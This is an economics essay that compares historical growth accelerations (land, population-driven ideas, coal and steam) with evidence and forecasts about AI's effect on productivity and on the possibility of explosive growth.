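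England's population grew from 6 million in 1740 to almost 20 million in 1860. Output per person would have fallen by almost half if capital had grown at the same rate, productivity had not changed, and land had remained as important as before.

Bouscasse and colleagues infer from rents that land became less important. More people and more capital on the same land should have made land scarce and expensive, but rents rose only modestly after 1760. Consistent with this, Crafts reports that profits rose from 17.2 to 31.3 percent of GDP between 1770 and 1860 while labour's share changed little, so most of the increase came out of landowners' share.

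If Bouscasse and colleagues had not allowed for the falling need for land, they would have estimated productivity growth in the early 19th century at 16 percent per decade instead of 5 percent. About two-thirds of the apparent growth therefore came from needing less land.

Less dependence on land also meant that later productivity growth raised wages more. In this model, higher wages lead to a larger population, which pushes wages down again because land is limited. Productivity growth of 6 percent per decade would eventually have multiplied wages by 4 if land had kept its old importance, but by 19 if land was only as important as it was in 1860. This could help explain why earlier periods of prosperity, such as those in ancient Rome and Song China, did not lead to lasting growth.

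But Britain's imports of food and raw cotton could also explain the low rents, because they reduced demand for British land. An escape from scarce land is also hard to extend as an explanation to other accelerations. The forum post *Explosive growth from substitution*, which supports this explanation for the Industrial Revolution, notes that the invention of farming raised productivity greatly without making land less important. The American accelerations of the 1920s and 1990s didn't depend on an escape from scarce farmland either.

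### More people, more ideas

Another explanation is that growth causes more growth. *Population Growth and Technological Change* (Kremer 1993) starts from the fact that inventing an idea takes the same resources however many people use it. If each person has the same chance of inventing something, a population twice as large produces twice as many ideas, and everyone can use them.

Kremer combines this with the assumption that, for most of history, better technology led to more people instead of higher incomes. In simplified symbols:

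g(A) = c × N

g(N) = g(A) ÷ s = (c ÷ s) × N

N is population, A is the level of technology, c measures how inventive each person is, and s is land's share of output. If s is one-third, a 1 percent improvement in technology can support about 3 percent more people. The growth rate of population is then proportional to population.

This is much faster than ordinary compound growth. A population that grows by a constant 1 percent a year doubles about every 70 years. If the growth rate starts at 1 percent but rises in proportion to the population, the first doubling takes 50 years, the second 25 and the third 12.5, and the population becomes infinite after 100 years. Economists call this hyperbolic growth. It can't continue forever, and Kremer expects it to stop when incomes rise and people choose to have fewer children.

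Kremer's population figures roughly fit the pattern until the late 20th century:

| Year | World population | Growth per year over the following period |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 BC | 4 million | 0.0045% |
| AD 1 | 170 million | 0.056% |
| 1500 | 425 million | 0.25% |
| 1900 | 1,625 million | 0.83% |
| 1960 | 3,019 million | 2.0% |
| 1980 | 4,450 million | 1.8% |

Between 10,000 BC and 1960, population rose about 750-fold and its growth rate about 450-fold.

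Kremer also found a natural experiment. When the ice sheets melted about 12,000 years ago, rising seas cut off the Americas, Australia and Tasmania from the Old World and from one another. The larger regions started with more people, so they should have advanced faster. By 1500 the Old World had the most advanced technology, followed by the Americas, then Australia, then Tasmania, the same order as by land area. The two orders would match by chance 1 time in 24.

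Population density gives a more mixed result. Density was 4.85 people per square kilometre in the Old World, 0.36 in the Americas and 0.026 in Australia, while estimates for Tasmania range from below the Australian figure to well above it. When Kremer set the model to match the Old World, it predicted only 0.056 for the Americas, less than a sixth of the estimated density. The regions also differed in climate and land quality, and four are too few to separate such causes.

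### A long acceleration or a single change?

In *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?*, Garfinkel (2020) examined the data behind this explanation and found very little support for it. As far as he could tell, Kremer's estimates for 10,000 BC to 400 BC come from a single speculative paragraph in an older book.

Other data sets provide little independent confirmation. *How have global population and GDP per capita changed over human history* (2023), a background paper for the book *What We Owe the Future*, traces the sources of two widely used series on world output. Angus Maddison's estimates for the years before 1500 draw heavily on the work of Colin McEvedy and Richard Jones, which was Kremer's main source. Brad DeLong's estimates use Kremer's population figures, as does the growth model in *Was an Industrial Revolution Inevitable?* (Jones, 1999).

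A moderate error in one population estimate can remove the early acceleration. By Kremer's figures, population grew by an average of 0.037 percent a year from 10,000 BC to AD 1 and by 0.061 percent from then until 1500. If the population in AD 1 was really 255 million instead of 170 million, the first rate rises to 0.042 percent and the second falls to 0.034 percent, which means growth slowed slightly.

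Garfinkel thinks the evidence fits a one-time change in the centuries around the Industrial Revolution at least as well as it fits a longer pattern of acceleration. On this view, growth was slow, with no clear upward trend, and then moved to a faster rate. He stresses that nobody knows much about growth rates before modern times.

A commenter on Garfinkel's essay accepts that the population figures for AD 1 are unreliable but still defends continuous acceleration. The commenter argues that a model of steady growth with sudden jumps needs more assumptions, because someone has to choose the date and size of each jump, and that it fits the better data poorly, because growth kept rising after 1500. The commenter prefers David Roodman's model, from a report for the funder Open Philanthropy, which adds random shocks to hyperbolic growth. The shocks allow for plagues and wars, which reduced population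 without ending the long-run trend. But Roodman mainly compared hyperbolic growth with a constant growth rate, which is easier to reject than Garfinkel's one-time change.

Kremer's own tests for a break in 1800 are inconclusive because the result depends on where the data end. He found no statistical sign of a break with data up to 1990, but it was possible to find one with data ending around 1960. He thought a real increase in people's ability to invent was plausible. In that case, the explanation would combine population growth with a better way of inventing.

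The idea that more people produce more ideas is reasonable, and evidence from the isolated regions gives it some support for the period before 1500. But the evidence that growth followed a precise hyperbolic curve for 10,000 years is weak. The idea is also of little use for explaining accelerations that last only a decade or two. Kremer accepts that political and economic institutions may matter more than population over short periods.

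### Did growth begin before steam?

Bouscasse and colleagues date the start of English productivity growth to around 1600, more than a century before Newcomen's engine, so steam can't have started that growth. At the rate they estimate, productivity would have risen by nearly 50 percent by 1800, when steam's contribution was still negligible.

The date when growth began is less certain than the conclusion about steam. In their simplest model, Bouscasse and colleagues put the probability that growth began before 1640 at 60 percent, and before 1680 at 73 percent. Their fuller models also favour 1600. These results make it unlikely, but far from impossible, that growth began with the Glorious Revolution of 1688, which strengthened Parliament and, according to some historians, made property more secure. Stephen Broadberry and others have estimated that English GDP per person was already growing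 slowly in the late Middle Ages.

Earlier changes fit the date better. Printing had spread after 1450, literacy was rising, and London grew from 55,000 people in 1520 to 475,000 in 1670, probably because of international trade. Bouscasse and colleagues list these and several other possible causes without claiming to know which mattered. Their measure of productivity includes gains from trade and better institutions, so 17th-century growth need not have come mainly from new technology.

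Coal use also grew before steam engines existed. The energy figures below, which Bouscasse and colleagues take from Wrigley, cover England and Wales. They include the food and feed that powered people and animals.

| | 1560 | 1700 | 1800 | 1850 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total energy use (petajoules) | 65 | 169 | 517 | 1,835 |
| Coal's share | 11% | 50% | 79% | 92% |

In 1700, steam engines burned none of the coal, which was used mostly for heat. Even in 1800, engines probably burned only about a tenth of it, assuming they used 20 pounds per horsepower-hour and ran for 5,000 hours a year. Coal was therefore replacing firewood, and saving land, long before steam power was important.

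Some of the productivity growth after 1600 may reflect this use of coal. Bouscasse and colleagues assume that land's importance stayed constant until the 1760s, because they have no data on the capital stock before then. If coal was already making land less important, their model would count the gain as productivity growth.

Their estimates also can't show whether the Industrial Revolution was sudden. In their model, average productivity growth can change only in steps, so a gradual increase would look like a step, and they chose 1810 in advance as the date of the second one. Even their finding of no growth before 1600 is compatible with Kremer's explanation, because his figures imply productivity growth of only about 0.4 percent per decade between 1200 and 1500, too little for their data to rule out.

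The rise of professional engineers after 1760 came too late to explain why growth began, but its timing fits the faster growth of the 19th century. Trade, literacy and coal could have started growth in the 17th century, while better ways of inventing kept it going. Mokyr's point about diminishing returns supports this, since gains from trade alone would probably have faded.

### What a new technology would change

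These explanations also differ on how much a new technology can do. If growth comes from many separate improvements, even an important technology is just one of many contributors. Its effect depends on how much of the economy uses it and how quickly better firms replace worse ones. The growth accounts for steam and electricity measure this kind of effect fairly well, apart from spillovers.

If growth depends on how people invent, a technology matters most when it makes other inventions easier. Growth accounting doesn't attribute those inventions to the technology, so evidence of this effect would have to come from data on inventors, as in Hanlon's study of patents.

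If a scarce input holds back output, a technology that replaces that input can matter far more than its cost suggests. Coal reduced England's need for land in this way, and a sign of this was that rents fell as a share of income. The gain is large only if the input was the main limit on output, and it lasts until something else becomes scarce.

In Kremer's model, a technology speeds up growth by supporting more people, who then produce more ideas. Farming did this for thousands of years. In rich countries, higher incomes no longer lead to larger families, so a technology that only raises output would not restore this feedback.

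## How much has AI added so far, and what do forecasts based on cost shares predict?

AI can add to output through companies' spending on data centres, which creates work for builders and equipment makers, and through its use, which may let people produce more per hour. By late 2026 the spending had raised American GDP by a few tenths of a percent. The gain from use was harder to find, and most economists who looked for it thought the recent rise in productivity growth was mainly due to other causes.

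Data-centre construction adds to GDP growth only while spending on it keeps rising. Once spending levels off, GDP stays higher but construction no longer adds to growth, so a lasting acceleration would have to come from higher productivity.

### Building AI

By the autumn of 2026, American spending on data centres and their equipment had reached about 2.5 percent of GDP, or $840 billion a year. In Brookings' *The $10 trillion question*, the economist Stijn Van Nieuwerburgh projects a total of $10.3 trillion from 2025 to 2032. That would average 3.63 percent of US GDP a year, a larger share than in the railway, highway and telecommunications booms.

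Furman (2026), in *The AI Boom's Two Engines*, ran the Federal Reserve's model of the American economy with and without data-centre spending above its 2015–22 trend. This extra spending began in mid-2024 and reached 1.3 percent of GDP by the third quarter of 2026. Furman estimates that it raised GDP by only about 0.3 percent.

The effect is small because most of the equipment comes from abroad, and GDP counts only what a country produces itself. If a company spends $100 on a data centre and $75 of that goes to foreign suppliers, investment rises by $100, imports rise by $75, and GDP rises by $25. Furman assumes the same 75 percent import share, which leaves a quarter of 1.3 percent, or about 0.3 percent. The accompanying stock market boom roughly doubles the effect, to 0.6 percent. He estimates that if both the spending and the boom ended, growth would fall by about half a percentage point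 in the next year and a quarter of a point the year after.

Calculations that only add up spending give much larger numbers. Fortune (2025) reported an earlier one by Furman, in which investment in information-processing equipment and software made up 92 percent of American growth in the first half of 2025, although it was only 4 percent of GDP. This is a gross contribution, like growth accounting's figures for steam and computers, and it doesn't subtract imports. Furman said at the time that without the boom, lower interest rates and electricity prices would have helped other sectors make up perhaps half of the loss. Some displacement seems to have happened, since private investment in everything except computers, communications equipment and data centres fell from 16.8 percent of GDP in 2023–24 to 16.1 percent.

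Federal Reserve economists Paul Soto, Mason Thieu and Jeffrey Allen estimate that AI spending contributed 0.73 percentage points of the 2.1 percent GDP growth in the first quarter of 2026, according to Axios' *Imports mute AI's boost to GDP* (2026). They think the contribution would have been higher without imported parts. Because both figures are annual rates, the spending raised GDP by a little under 0.2 percent in the quarter itself.

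The imports matter less for world growth, because a server that an American company buys from abroad counts in the GDP of the country that made it. The extra spending equals 1.3 percent of American GDP, or about 0.3 percent of world output at market exchange rates, before subtracting any investment it displaced.

### Using AI

American labour productivity has grown faster since 2023 than in the years before. *Productivity-Driven Growth Confronts Elevated Inflation* (Li, 2026) separates TFP growth from the effects of more capital, a more skilled workforce, and firms working their staff and machines harder. The last row of the table is the difference between the first two rows.

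| Percentage points a year | 1996–2004 | 2005–22 | 2023 to mid-2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labour productivity growth | 3.3 | 1.5 | 2.5 |
| TFP growth | 2.0 | 0.5 | 0.7 |
| Capital, skills and harder use of inputs | 1.3 | 1.0 | 1.8 |

Labour productivity growth has risen by one percentage point since 2005–22, and TFP growth accounts for only 0.2 points of that rise. During the computer surge of 1996–2004, labour productivity grew 1.8 points faster than in 2005–22, and TFP growth accounts for 1.5 points of the difference.

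Figures for shorter periods are lower still. The economist Carl Benedikt Frey points out that a San Francisco Fed measure of TFP, adjusted for the business cycle, grew by 0.2 percent over the year to the end of 2025. Ilian Mihov, an economist at the business school INSEAD, calculates that TFP has fallen in 2026. One year of TFP data means little, though, because TFP is calculated as a residual, which includes measurement error.

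Carollo and colleagues at the Federal Reserve conclude that AI has had only a small effect on aggregate productivity growth so far. They think the recent pickup probably reflects causes that were at work before generative AI spread, although they expect AI to have large and persistent effects eventually. Syverson (2026) similarly argues that the acceleration began when AI investment was still tiny relative to the economy, and that it coincided with a wave of new businesses and job changes during the pandemic. But AI may have begun to contribute since then, and Syverson thinks it becomes a more plausible cause the longer the acceleration lasts. He estimates that productivity growth rose by 0.7 points, from 1.5 to 2.2 percent a year. If that continued for a decade, output per hour would end up about 7 percent higher than it would have at the old rate.

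If AI caused productivity to rise, the industries that use it most should have improved most, as economists once expected of factories with electric motors. The evidence is mixed:

- Çakır Melek and Miller (2026), in *A New U.S. Productivity Chapter?*, find that industries with more AI adoption had faster productivity growth, but that this explains little of the national pickup. A few industries account for most of the gains.
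- Li finds that of the four industries that have adopted AI most, only professional services has clearly raised its contribution to growth since before the pandemic. Information, finance and education have not.
- St. Louis Fed's *Early signs of AI-driven productivity growth in the information sector?* (2026) reports that productivity in the information sector has grown much faster than usual since generative AI arrived.

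The last two results are hard to reconcile. They use different comparison periods, and Li measures how much an industry adds to national growth, which also depends on the industry's size.

Furman is more optimistic than most about the effect so far. In an interview for *AI真的提高了生产力了吗？* (Feng 2026), he said that AI may have added about half a percentage point in total since 2019. He thinks only about a tenth of firms have worked out how to use AI well. The half-point estimate is plausible, because if AI were responsible for the whole 0.2-point rise in TFP growth since 2023, it would have added about 0.7 percent over three and a half years.

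Growth accounting would also credit AI with the income from its equipment, as it did with computers. In Furman's figures, the extra spending rose from nothing to 1.3 percent of GDP in a little over two years. As a rough estimate, that would build up equipment worth about 1.5 percent of a year's GDP. If the equipment earns 40 percent of its value a year, to cover rapid depreciation and a normal profit, it adds 0.6 percent to output, or almost 0.3 percentage points a year to growth. But in the middle of an investment boom, nobody knows whether the data centres already earn that much.

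The late 1990s are a reason for caution about all these low figures. The San Francisco Fed's statistical model, with data to the end of 2025, gives a 57 percent chance that the economy is in a high-growth period based on labour productivity, but only 21 percent based on TFP. The two measures diverged in the same way from about mid-1996, when labour productivity sped up before TFP. But this pattern would also appear if firms were buying equipment that never paid off, so it is weak evidence of a coming surge.

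### The formula behind the forecasts

In 2024 Daron Acemoglu, an economist at MIT, forecast that AI would raise TFP by 0.66 percent over ten years. Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel forecast 6.8 percent in the same year, using the same formula. MIT Stone Center's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI on Productivity* compares their inputs. In symbols, the formula is:

TFP gain = E × P × S × L

E is the share of GDP that comes from tasks exposed to AI, which are those AI could do or help with. P is the share of those tasks that firms will find profitable to automate. S is the average saving in labour costs on these tasks, and L is labour's share of the total cost of these tasks.

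Multiplying the first two inputs gives the share of GDP that AI affects, and the last two give the fall in costs there. Multiplying that share by the fall in costs is an application of Hulten's theorem.

In Acemoglu's forecast, AI affects 20% × 23% = 4.6% of the economy and cuts costs there by 27% × 53.5% = 14.4%. Multiplying the two gives a gain of 0.66%. In Aghion and Bunel's forecast, AI affects 60% × 50% = 30% of the economy and cuts costs there by 40% × 57% = 22.8%, which gives a gain of 6.8%.

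| Input | Acemoglu | Aghion and Bunel | Ratio | Acemoglu's forecast with only this input changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exposed tasks, share of GDP (E) | 20% | 60% | 3.0 | 2.0% |
| Share profitable to automate (P) | 23% | 50% | 2.2 | 1.4% |
| Saving in labour costs (S) | 27% | 40% | 1.5 | 1.0% |
| Labour's share of costs (L) | 53.5% | 57% | 1.07 | 0.7% |
| TFP gain over ten years | 0.66% | 6.8% | 10.3 | |

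Most of the tenfold gap comes from different estimates of how much of the economy AI affects. Aghion and Bunel's estimate is 6.5 times Acemoglu's, while their estimate of the cost saving is only 1.6 times his.

Dividing these TFP gains by 0.65, as for steam, includes the investment that follows from them. Acemoglu's inputs then give a labour productivity gain of about 1.0 percent over the decade, or 0.1 percentage points a year, which is a quarter of steam's peak contribution in Britain. Aghion and Bunel's inputs give about 10.5 percent, or 1.0 points a year, which is two-thirds of ICT's peak contribution in the United States.

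### What has happened to the inputs since 2024

Anton Korinek, Charles Jones and three colleagues published three scenarios with similar inputs in 2026, for the AI company Anthropic. The scenarios extend only to 2030.

| | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of tasks affected | 20% | 30% | 50% |
| Share of cases where people use AI | 20% | 40% | 60% |
| Fall in cost per case | 26% | 36% | 55% |
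| Labour's share of costs | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| TFP gain over six years | 0.7% | 3.1% | 13.4% |
| TFP gain per year | 0.12 points | 0.51 points | 2.10 points |

The modest scenario, which is the lowest, has almost the same inputs and total gain as Acemoglu's forecast, but it reaches that gain in six years, by 2030, instead of in ten, by the mid-2030s. Aghion and Bunel's annual figure falls between those of the substantial and extreme scenarios.

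The Bennett School of Public Policy's *Why we won't live in an 'AI economy'* (2026) reports that the three scenarios correspond to GDP growth of 2.4, 5.4 and 15.4 percent a year. An average TFP gain of 2.1 points a year can't produce 15.4 percent growth by itself, so the rest has to come from other parts of the model or from gains that speed up sharply towards 2030.

AI can do more tasks than it could in 2024, and more cheaply. Carollo and colleagues cite evidence that new models can complete increasingly long software tasks, and that better algorithms make models about three times as efficient each year. Acemoglu's first two inputs therefore look low as estimates of what would be technically possible and profitable by 2034. Firms' use of AI lags behind what the technology can do.

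The saving per task is less certain. Frey cites a large study of customer support in which an AI assistant raised productivity by 14 percent, equivalent to a 12 percent fall in labour time per case. In another trial, access to AI made experienced software developers 19 percent slower, but that trial tested tools from early 2025, and models have improved greatly since.

If the forecast gains arrived evenly from the start of 2024, TFP would be 0.2 percent higher by the end of 2026 using Acemoglu's inputs and 2 percent higher using Aghion and Bunel's. Furman's figure of half a point is closer to Acemoglu's. This supports Acemoglu's forecast only mildly, because steam, electricity and computers all made their largest contributions late.

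Newer forecasts still differ widely. According to the Canadian bank BMO, the US Congressional Budget Office expects generative AI to add about 0.1 points a year to TFP growth over the next decade, close to Acemoglu's figure. In November 2025 Anthropic estimated that current models could add 1.8 points a year to labour productivity growth, and in early 2026 it cut this to between 1.0 and 1.2. BMO notes that Anthropic has an interest in optimistic numbers, though this revision was downward.

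### Why AI might not match computers

Frey (2026), in *AI Productivity Growth Won't Match the Computer Revolution*, argues that even a repeat of the computer surge would be lucky. Computers and the internet sped up calculation and the search for information, and users could mostly trust the results. A spreadsheet could spread a bad input but did not get the arithmetic wrong. AI produces the work itself, such as a legal brief or code, and its mistakes can look convincing, so someone who knows the subject has to check it. Frey calls this added work the "verification tax".

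Suppose a report takes an hour to write. With AI, the writer spends 10 minutes getting a draft and 35 minutes checking it, which saves a quarter of the time. If the checking takes an hour, the job takes 17 percent longer than it would without AI. Frey expects AI to help most where mistakes do little harm and are easy to spot, as in customer support, and least in fields such as law and finance. In April 2026 the law firm Sullivan & Cromwell had to answer for a court filing with AI-invented citations, which opposing lawyers had found. Frey also worries that firms will train fewer junior staff, and so have fewer people able to check AI's work later.

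This argument concerns S, the saving per task in the formula, and is a good reason to distrust estimates based only on how fast AI produces a draft. But the customer support and software trials measured finished work, so their results already include the time people spent checking. Checking can also come to take less work. Programmers can test code automatically, and Frey himself expects audit trails and professional standards to make checking easier, though more slowly than the models improve.

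His comparison also leaves out the part of the computer surge that came from making ICT equipment more efficiently, which didn't depend on anyone checking a computer's work. AI could contribute in the same way. An industry that produces 0.2 percent of GDP and triples its efficiency every year would add about 0.2 points a year to TFP growth, provided statisticians recorded the improvement, but they may be missing some of it. Carollo and colleagues note that software prices have risen, perhaps partly because software now includes AI features. If statisticians count an improvement in quality as a price increase, they understate output.

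### What would an Industrial Revolution look like today?

Clancy (2026), in *Is the Industrial Revolution a good precedent for explosive economic growth today?*, argues that comparing explosive growth to the Industrial Revolution is misleading. People who expect explosive growth often make this comparison. British GDP per person grew by about 0.07 percent a year between 1252 and 1652 and about 1.02 percent a year from 1850 to 1913, roughly 15 times faster. They can point out that anyone in the 1700s who had called such an acceleration impossible would have been wrong.

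Clancy objects that growth before the Industrial Revolution was very low on average but varied widely from year to year. Ten times the average was only 0.7 percent, and years with that much growth were fairly common. Today, ten times the average would be more than 20 percent, which is much rarer. Someone in the 1700s would therefore have found the later growth rate more familiar than people today would find explosive growth.

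Clancy therefore measures the acceleration in standard deviations of annual growth, a measure of how far growth in a typical year is from the average. The calculation is:

equivalent rise today = (1.02 − 0.07) × (standard deviation today ÷ standard deviation then)

For example, if the standard deviation was 4 percentage points then and is 3 points now, the same acceleration would be about 0.7 points today. Using the real data, Clancy finds that it would raise growth in the richest economies to around 2.8 percent a year.

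Rinehart (2026) notes in *The Industrial Revolution Was Slower Than You Think* that British GDP grew by 2.3 percent a year in its strongest industrial decades, about as fast as American GDP did from 2000 to 2025.

*AI worsens climate change, integrated assessment shows* (Ye, Tol and Wang, 2026) uses the same episode differently, as one of the past technologies that set a range for AI's effect on growth in a model of the climate and the economy. If AI resembles ICT, output per person grows by about 2.1 percent a year in the second half of the century. If it resembles the Industrial Revolution, growth reaches 4.1 percent in 2100, compared with 1.8 percent without AI.

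| Way of carrying the Industrial Revolution over to today | Resulting growth |
|---|---|
| Multiply 2 percent growth by 15 | About 30% a year |
| Add 0.95 points to 2 percent growth | About 3% a year |
| Same number of standard deviations (Clancy) | About 2.8% a year |
| Model of AI as an industrial revolution (Ye and colleagues) | 4.1% a year in 2100 |

Clancy's method shows how strange the change would have seemed at the time better than the multiple of 15 does. But a lasting rise in growth is very different from a single good year. Much of the variation in an old farming economy came from good and bad harvests, which largely cancel out over time. Even if they did not, and annual growth had a standard deviation of 4 points, the average over 50 years would have a standard deviation of less than 0.6 points. A lasting rise of 0.95 points was large by comparison. Errors in the old data also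 make growth look more variable than it was, so the acceleration looks smaller by Clancy's measure.

How much growth varied in the past also has no bearing on how much work AI can do. Clancy has a good answer to people who cite the Industrial Revolution as proof that growth can multiply by 15. The 2.8 percent figure should not be read as a forecast. In *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*, Moll and Imas (2026), who are also sceptical of explosive growth, think 4 to 5 percent is a reasonable baseline.

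### Large savings and new tasks

The forecasting formula is based on Hulten's theorem and, like the theorem, is accurate only for fairly small changes. The table below tests the formula on Aghion and Bunel's case, in which AI affects 30 percent of the economy and costs there fall by 22.8 percent, and on a case in which those costs fall by 99 percent. The table uses the same standard model as the earlier example of an activity that becomes less productive, with different assumptions about how readily buyers switch to what has become cheaper.

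| | Output gain if costs fall by 22.8% | Output gain if costs fall by 99% |
|---|---|---|
| The forecasting formula | 6.8% | 30% |
| Buyers can't switch | 7.3% | 42% |
| Cobb–Douglas | 8.1% | 298% |
| Buyers switch easily (elasticity of 2) | 8.9% | About 3,000% |

The formula works well for the savings that its users assumed in 2024. If AI automated the same tasks almost completely, the formula's estimate could be too low by a little or by a factor of 100, depending on what people do with the cheaper output. Acemoglu's forecast is low because it assumes that AI will produce modest savings in a small part of the economy, so it isn't evidence that AI's effects will stay modest.

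A hypothetical forecast from 1830 shows how relying on the list of tasks can go wrong. Steam power then cost British users about 1 percent of GDP, and the cost of a horsepower fell by 80 percent over the next 80 years. Someone who knew both numbers in 1830 and multiplied them would have predicted a total gain of 0.8 percent of GDP. By Crafts's estimate, the saving from 1870 to 1910 alone was 1.84 percent, not counting railways or steamships. The forecast would have been too low because Britain came to use almost 60 times as much steam power in its factories and mines, and because railways barely existed in 1830.

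Acemoglu, like Aghion and Bunel, avoids part of this mistake by estimating how many tasks AI will affect in the future instead of how many it affects now. But these estimates count only tasks that people already do, so they leave out new medicines and services that nobody offers yet. The Bennett School similarly complains that most economic studies of AI estimate how much it will raise productivity and rarely examine what people will want from it. The estimates also leave out faster research. Carollo and colleagues say that AI already appears to be speeding up research directly, and cite its solution of the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous problem in the mathematics of fluids.

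These forecasts also omit spillovers between firms, but electricity offers a rough guide to their size. By the highest estimate, spillovers in factories multiplied electricity's contribution in the 1920s by 3.5. Multiplying Aghion and Bunel's forecast by the same factor would give 2.4 points of TFP growth a year. That would be a larger acceleration than any in the American record, but far short of explosive growth.

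### A few past cases

Steam, electricity and computers all failed to produce explosive growth, but three cases are too few to rule out much. If each had a 50 percent chance of producing it, all three would still fail one time in eight. Counting the internal combustion engine as a fourth lowers that to one in sixteen. The 15 technologies that Comin and Hobijn studied would make a larger sample. If each of those had a 20 percent chance, all 15 would fail only about 4 percent of the time. But most of them were much narrower than electricity, so their failure is weak evidence about AI.

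In *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?*, Garfinkel concludes that history gives less reason to expect explosive growth than people might suppose. This weakens one argument for explosive growth, but the historical sample is too small to show that such growth is unlikely.

The growth accounts are more useful because they link the small contributions of earlier technologies to their small shares of national income. Steam's share was 4.9 percent in 1870–1910, close to the 4.6 percent of the economy that AI affects in Acemoglu's forecast. With Aghion and Bunel's inputs, AI affects 30 percent of the economy, so the earlier technologies are a much poorer guide to its effect on growth.

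## Could AI break the historical pattern?

Steam engines and ICT accounted for only a small share of national income, while American workers earn about 60 percent. People who expect AI to accelerate growth far more than earlier technologies did often start from this difference, because a machine that could do any worker's job would compete for labor's much larger share.

Under standard growth accounting, each input would have to grow at the rate shown below to add 10 percentage points to annual output growth.

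| Input | Share of income | Growth needed to add 10 points a year |
|---|---|---|
| Steam engines in factories and mines, Britain, 1870–1910 | 2.2% | 455% |
| ICT capital, United States, 1996–2001 | 6.3% | 159% |
| Labour, United States today | 60% | 17% |

Firms can expand their stock of machines at rates a human workforce can't match. In the early 1990s, their stock of computer hardware grew by about 17 percent a year.

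Even if AI could do any job, it would add little to output at first. Suppose that AI systems equal 1 percent of the human workforce and that their number doubles every year while everything else stays the same. They would raise output by 0.6 percent in the first year, 4 percent in the fourth and 22 percent in the seventh. AI's small contribution up to 2026 is therefore poor evidence against a later acceleration. But the example assumes that AI can do any job, which is the main point in dispute.

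### When growth becomes explosive

Aghion, Jones and Jones, in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, treat AI as the latest stage of the automation that began with the Industrial Revolution. They start from a model by Joseph Zeira in which production consists of many tasks, and people do each task until a machine can do it. Output follows the Cobb–Douglas function, but the exponent α now stands for the share of tasks that machines do. With that change, the earlier formula for long-run growth still holds:

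g(Y/L) = g(A) ÷ (1 − α)

| Share of tasks that machines do (α) | Growth in output per worker if A grows by 1% a year |
|---|---|
| 35% | 1.5% |
| 60% | 2.5% |
| 90% | 10% |
| 97% | 33% |

As the economy grows, more money is available to invest in machines. The fewer tasks that still need people, the less a shortage of workers limits how much the machines can produce. In this model, growth becomes explosive only when machines do nearly all tasks.

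Aghion and colleagues acknowledge a problem with the model. It implies that growth and capital's share of income should both have risen as machines took over many tasks in the 20th century, yet both stayed roughly constant. They explain this with Baumol's cost disease. When productivity rises fast in farming or manufacturing, prices there fall and those industries shrink as a share of the economy. Growth then depends on what is "essential and yet hard to improve", and it can stay steady even with near-complete automation. The same limit applies to research, so growth need not explode if AI does most of the steps in making a discovery but people remain essential to the others.

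Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Explosive growth from AI automation*, consider AI that can replace people across the whole economy. They define explosive growth as a year in which world output is more than 30 percent above its previous peak. Their first model is:

Y = A × Kᵝ

K stands for every input that investment can increase, including AI workers. Research raises A, but with diminishing returns, because new ideas get harder to find. Erdil and Besiroglu use an estimate that each 1 percent rise in research effort eventually raises American TFP by 0.32 percent. Growth explodes if:

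β + 0.32 > 1

If β is 1, doubling the inputs doubles output, and doubling research effort eventually adds another 25 percent, so output rises 2.5-fold. The economy can invest the extra output in more AI workers and more research, so each doubling takes less time than the last. This is Kremer's feedback between people and ideas, which broke down when families stopped having more children as they got richer. AI workers would restore it, because richer firms could always build more of them.

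As long as production needs human workers, K includes only ordinary capital. β is then about 0.35 and the sum is 0.67, well short of 1. This would explain why steam, electricity and computers did not set off the feedback. Even with AI workers, the margin is not large. If land, minerals and other inputs that firms can't easily multiply had a combined exponent above 0.32, β would be too low for growth to explode.

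In their second model, Erdil and Besiroglu assume no new ideas at all. Growth can still exceed 30 percent a year if AI workers are cheap enough:

cost of one AI worker ≤ s^(10/7) × $150,000

Here s is the share of output that the economy saves and invests.

| Saving rate | Highest cost per AI worker for 30% growth |
|---|---|
| 10% | $5,600 |
| 20% | $15,000 |
| 30% | $26,900 |
| 40% | $40,500 |

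At 2023 prices, enough chips to match the computing done by a human brain cost an estimated $15,000, so a saving rate of 20 percent, which many Western countries have reached, would be enough. The estimate excludes the cost of robot bodies. If each AI worker also needed a $30,000 robot, the same formula would give growth of about 14 percent a year.

The formula also assumes that equipment loses far less than 30 percent of its value a year. If AI workers wore out at 20 percent a year, firms would have to add new ones equal to half the existing number each year for the total to grow by 30 percent. The saving rate is uncertain too. EconoTimes' *Economist's Automation Model Puts Annual Growth at 11.7% or 2.2%* (2026) describes a model by Jesús Fernández-Villaverde in which growth takes one rate or the other depending on how saving responds to automation.

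Erdil and Besiroglu put the odds of widespread automation and explosive growth by 2100 at about even. They think regulation could prevent it, but probably only if countries cooperated for a long time.

### AI as a researcher

Earlier machines helped researchers calculate and measure, but people still had to find the solutions. AI now finds some of them. In November 2026, Anthropic's model Claude and the mathematician Levent Alpoge proved the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers from 1859. According to Mowshowitz's *AI #196* (2026), Anthropic then used Claude to shorten the proof from 17.4 million lines to 76,000 in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. Other AI proofs were arriving quickly, including some from Google.

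Mathematics is an unusually favourable case because a proof needs no laboratory or factory. EconoTimes' *AI's Economic Impact May Turn on Two Capability Thresholds* (2026) reports scenarios in which AI takes over the nonphysical part of research and scientific output rises 15-fold in computer science and statistics, but only doubles in some other fields.

Even a large one-time jump in research would not make growth explosive. By the estimate Erdil and Besiroglu use, 15 times as much research effort across the economy would eventually raise TFP about 2.4-fold. If that took 40 years, it would add 2.2 percent a year. Doubling research effort would add less than 0.6 percent a year over the same period.

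Explosive growth would need a feedback loop in which better technology leads to more research. This loop would be fastest in AI research, where AI systems would find better ways to train AI on existing chips, and the improved systems would then find further improvements. Some researchers call this a software-only singularity.

In *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, Patel (2026) interviewed Ege Erdil, now at Google DeepMind, and Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote the forecast AI 2027. Erdil put the chance of such a feedback loop within three years at 10 to 20 percent, and Kokotajlo put it above 50 percent. They disagree about how far AI can improve on a fixed supply of chips and real-world data, and no earlier technology provides a test of that.

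### The weak-link reply

Jones and Tonetti (2026) argue in *Past Automation and Future A.I.* that most production is a chain of tasks in which the weakest links limit total output, however much the others improve. A builder who gets free architectural drawings instantly, for example, still has to wait for the concrete to set.

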